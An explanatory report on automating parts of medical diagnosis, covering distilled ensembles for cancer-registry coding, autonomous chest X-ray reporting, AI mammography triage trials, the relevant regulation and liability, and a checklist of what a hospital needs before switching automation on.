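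In *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained 1,000 networks, differing only in random seed, on about 1.5 million reports from five registries. For each code, they chose a confidence threshold that gave 97% accuracy on validation data, then tested the system on 441,732 reports from a sixth registry.

Registries don't have the computers to run 1,000 networks on every report, so De Angeli and colleagues used distillation, which trains one network to imitate the ensemble:

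1. Run all 1,000 networks on each training report and average their probabilities.
2. Use these averages as the new labels. A report that staff had coded as "upper gum" might now be labelled 50% upper gum and 50% lower gum.
3. Train one new network, the student, on the same reports with the new labels.

The student learns to be less confident about reports on which the ensemble was divided. These are the shares of reports that each system answered at the sixth registry, with the share of correct answers in brackets:

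| Code | Possible values | Single network, average | Student | Ensemble of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ | 70 | 90.6% (96.1%) | 91.1% (96.3%) | 92.2% (96.2%) |
| Subsite | 326 | 34.5% (94.4%) | 36.3% (94.8%) | 39.0% (94.6%) |
| Side | 7 | 87.8% (96.1%) | 88.5% (96.2%) | 89.6% (96.1%) |
| Histology | 639 | 23.9% (95.1%) | 27.2% (95.8%) | 34.2% (95.8%) |
| Behaviour | 4 | 99.5% (97.7%) | 100.0% (97.6%) | 99.4% (98.0%) |

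The student answered 7,996 more reports than a single network for subsite (1.8 percentage points) and 14,710 more for histology (3.3 points), with slightly fewer total errors on both tasks. But on histology, its gain in coverage was only about a third of the full ensemble's. Some of the student's gain may be luck, because De Angeli and colleagues trained only one student, and their confidence intervals imply that the coverage of individual networks on histology typically varied by about 1.6 points between seeds.

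Every system missed the 97% accuracy target on every code except behaviour. On subsite, the student model was wrong on 5.2% of the reports it answered, instead of the intended 3%. De Angeli and colleagues think setting a higher target on the validation data would easily fix this, but they did not test it. A registry would also need to check some of its own reports to know how much higher to set the target.

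De Angeli and colleagues also read reports on which all 1,000 networks had given the same "wrong" answer. In every report they read, the human code was wrong. Staff had coded one tumour as stomach cancer, for example, although the report was about the oesophagus. Lockfisch and colleagues, by contrast, attributed the shared errors in their chest X-ray results to biases in the models. A pathology report usually states the diagnosis in words, so a network that reads it is less likely to be systematically wrong than one that classifies an image. De Angeli and colleagues don't say how many reports they read, so a registry should not assume that all its unanimous errors are clerical.

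A hospital that distils its ensemble into a single student model also loses the individual models' votes. The student produces one probability per answer, which doesn't show whether the original models disagreed or were all unsure. Running five or ten models may be a better compromise, because most of the reduction in confident errors came from the first ten members. There was no further reduction beyond about 200 members.

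### What registries automate now

In early 2024, Hanson and Hsu, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the US National Cancer Institute, reported that registries were automatically coding 23% to 27% of pathology reports with more than 98% accuracy. Their system was running at 19 registries and saving about 14,000 hours of work a year. By September, according to Hanson (2024), the share had reached about 32%, or some 270,000 reports. The goal had been 50% by the end of 2024.

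These shares are far below the 90% that De Angeli and colleagues reached for the organ, probably because a report needs all five codes and histology is the limiting one. It is also unclear what the 98% refers to. If it is the accuracy of each code, up to 10% of the reports could contain at least one wrong code.

The registries use a single network that can abstain, so their system doesn't rely on agreement between models. Hanson and Hsu listed a combination of two different systems only as something to assess. HHS's inventory entry *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project* classifies the work as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. A wrong code distorts cancer statistics but doesn't change the patient's treatment, so the registries' experience doesn't prove that automated diagnosis is safe in hospitals.

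Registries also use AI at an earlier stage, to discard reports that don't concern a cancer they have to record. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, describe what happened when Kentucky adopted a filter trained in Seattle. It had been 98.6% accurate in Seattle, but in Kentucky it let through so many irrelevant reports that staff had much more to read. They trained the same kind of network on 1.4 million Kentucky reports and compared the two on 418,166 others:

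| | Seattle filter | Kentucky filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant reports discarded | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Irrelevant reports sent to staff | 18.3% | 9.7% |

The true difference may be larger, because the Seattle filter had already discarded about half of the test reports, and these counted as irrelevant although nobody had read them. If one of them described a real cancer, the Seattle filter was still scored as correct for discarding that report. The Kentucky filter flagged 4.6% of these reports, nearly 10,000, and some of its apparent false alarms may be cancers that the registry missed.

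The human labels were also unreliable. Independent reviewers checked 600 reports, half of which had been labelled relevant, and judged only 39.8% of the 600 to be relevant. At least 61 of the 300 "relevant" reports were therefore mislabelled. The original staff had worked fast and kept anything doubtful, which is sensible when the aim is to miss nothing. But an error rate of 0.3% measured against their labels is much less exact than it looks.

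### Normal chest X-rays

Hospitals take large numbers of chest X-rays, and many show nothing wrong. When ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit, classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes the report without a radiologist. It leaves the other X-rays to radiologists.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* tested ChestLink retrospectively on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. The software recognized 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays. It would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, but ten of them were abnormal, including one with a critical abnormality. The error rate among its automated reports was therefore 7.7%, much higher than a reader might expect from the 99.1%, because 72% of the patients had some abnormality. The radiologists' reports had mentioned an abnormality in just 72.3% of the abnormal cases, so the comparison still favours the software.

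A larger UK replay covered 82,761 X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* says ChestLink could have reported 9,821 of them autonomously, or about 12%. Clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 cases that ChestLink classified as normal, and the researchers considered 15 of these clinically significant.

The share of X-rays such software can clear depends on how many misses a hospital accepts. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes another Danish study, in which the software could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1% of the remarkable ones, or 47.1% while missing 1%. Allowing 2% raised the share only to 52.7%. The lead researcher noted that the AI's mistakes were potentially more serious for patients than the radiologists', probably because radiologists consider the patient's symptoms.

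In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) report a silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. Over 12 months, Annalise CXR Enterprise analysed 63,083 X-rays and called 12,422 of them normal. After removing cases in which a language program had misread the radiologist's report, experts found 31 clinically significant misses. The abstract gives a miss rate of 0.05%, which is the share of all X-rays analysed. For patients whose X-rays the system calls normal, the relevant rate is the share of those 12,422 X-rays, which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

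### Low-risk mammograms

Of the trials, AITIC came closest to clearing mammograms as normal without a human reader. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran it in Córdoba, Spain, with 31,301 women. A commercial system, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, mammograms scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no further reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Separately, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

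The AI strategy took 63.6% less reading and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. It also recalled about 220 more women. The rise in the recall rate exceeded the limit the researchers had set, according to the abstract in Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Many of the extra cancers were non-invasive, and some of these might never have harmed the patient.

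Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. The system had labelled 11 of these as low risk, and radiologists working with the AI had missed the other 13. Eleven in 19,917 automated answers is about one in 1,800, though with so few events the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Nobody knows how many cancers both strategies missed, because the trial could not assess interval cancers for each strategy separately. Standard reading continued alongside the AI, so no woman depended on the AI being right when it labelled her scan normal.

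The trade-off between reducing reading and missing cancers has improved. In 2019, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* estimated that using an AI score could remove about half of the reading but would miss 7% of the cancers that radiologists would have found. In Córdoba, the automated group was larger and contained 4.4% (11 of 252) of the cancers that either strategy found.

Other large studies kept a human reader for every woman. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. AI support reduced reading by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. But one radiologist still read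 each low-risk mammogram, so MASAI supports removing one of the two readers for these mammograms, but not both. In the UK study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI could only trigger an additional review after humans had decided not to recall a woman.

A silent run, in which a system reads new cases without affecting care, can also uncover problems that a test on past cases misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from NHS screening, with good results. When the researchers then ran it silently at 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the thresholds needed resetting.

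*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature up to 2025, concludes that evidence is lacking to support AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. AITIC, published later, provides some of that evidence, but only for low-risk cases at one Spanish centre.

### The results side by side

| Study | Kind of evidence | Share automated | Errors among automated cases | Compared with |
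|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound, Sadib and colleagues | Benchmark images | 68.9% | 4.7% | Recorded diagnosis |
| Subsite codes, student network, De Angeli and colleagues | Replay at a new registry | 36.3% | 5.2% | Registry's own codes |
| Dutch mammograms, RSNA | Replay | 38.1% | 1 cancer missed that screening had found | Double reading |
| UK chest X-rays, AuntMinnie | Replay | About 12% | 0.15% clinically significant | Clinicians' reports |
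| NHS chest X-rays, Storey and colleagues | Silent trial | 20% | 0.25% clinically significant | Radiologists' reports and expert review |
| Spanish mammograms, OncoDaily | Prospective paired trial | 63.6% | 0.06% had a cancer that standard reading found | Double reading of the same women |
| US pathology reports, Hanson | Routine use | About 32% | Under 2% | Not given |

The error column cannot be used to rank the systems, because disease was far rarer in some studies than in others. Standard reading found cancer in about 0.6% of the Spanish women, while 71.5% of the thyroid images showed it.

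Only the thyroid system deferred cases because its models disagreed. The distilled network was trained to imitate an ensemble but defers based on its own confidence, and the other systems use a score or confidence level from a single product. Some commercial products may average several networks, but the hospital sees only one result. Clinical trials have therefore tested selective automation but not the use of agreement between models to select cases, so a hospital can't use their results as evidence for its own ensemble.

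### What regulators require

In the European Union, diagnostic software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, and an independent body must first assess most such software. ChestLink, which produces fully automated reports, received its mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. A hospital that trains its own ensemble may be able to use an exemption for devices made and used within one health institution, if it can justify why no product on the market meets its patients' needs. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires that people can oversee a high-risk medical system and stop it, which need not mean that a person reads every case.

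In the United States, software that reads medical images to diagnose disease needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2018, after a trial with 900 patients, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. An authorization covers only the use the company applied for. Federal rules have also required a qualified physician to interpret mammograms since the 1990s, so an American clinic could not simply copy the Spanish workflow.

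In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices, and Great Britain accepts many that have a CE mark. Separate radiation rules require a recorded clinical evaluation of every diagnostic exposure. They place the duties on employers and trained staff, so a hospital should take legal advice before it uses a software report as that evaluation.

Screening programmes can have stricter rules than device law. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's breast screening programme, which follows a binding national guideline and has two radiologists read each examination independently. These rules still apply when an AI system has a CE mark.

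### Who answers for an automated error

Approval of a device does not determine who is liable when it harms someone. Clinicians are generally liable for their own decisions, manufacturers for defective products, and hospitals for failing to take reasonable care in choosing, setting up and monitoring equipment. When a system closes a case alone, no clinician has made a decision about that patient, so a claim would fall mainly on the hospital and the manufacturer. A hospital that built its own ensemble has the responsibilities of both.

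The details of liability depend on national law and, in the United States, largely on state law. The EU revised its product liability directive in 2024 to cover software explicitly, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The AITIC researchers call for studies of the legal and safety questions raised by leaving low-risk mammograms unread (Allegretto, 2026, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

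### What to ask for before switching automation on

A hospital should not automate any cases until it has satisfactory answers to the first six of these requests. It can work on the others during a silent trial, but should finish them before any patient's care depends on the system.

1. The exact decisions the system will make alone, such as clearing a patient or ordering a recall, and the authorization that covers them for this version of the software.
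2. The rule for abstaining, with its thresholds. If several models vote, the hospital also needs to know what differs between them.
3. The number of patients the system answered for, the number of wrong answers, and the number of sick patients it cleared. Percentages alone can hide a test with six negative answers or a convenient denominator.
4. The way researchers checked the patients whom the system cleared, including how long they followed them. A comparison with the system's own earlier output does not count.
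5. Results from a silent trial on the hospital's own patients, with thresholds chosen on some of them and tested on others.
6. Those results for each scanner, each large patient group and each disease that the system is supposed to recognize, including the rare ones.
7. The results of one good model with a confidence threshold at the same review load.
8. The error rate and reading time of the hospital's own clinicians on a list that contains only deferred cases.
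9. A plan and a budget for random audits of automated cases, with a named person in charge.
10. The abstention rate and error rate at which automation stops, who may stop it, and who reads the cases that day.
11. A written agreement with the supplier on liability, software updates and access to the system's records after an error.
12. The wording that tells patients when no clinician has looked at their case, and how they can ask for one.
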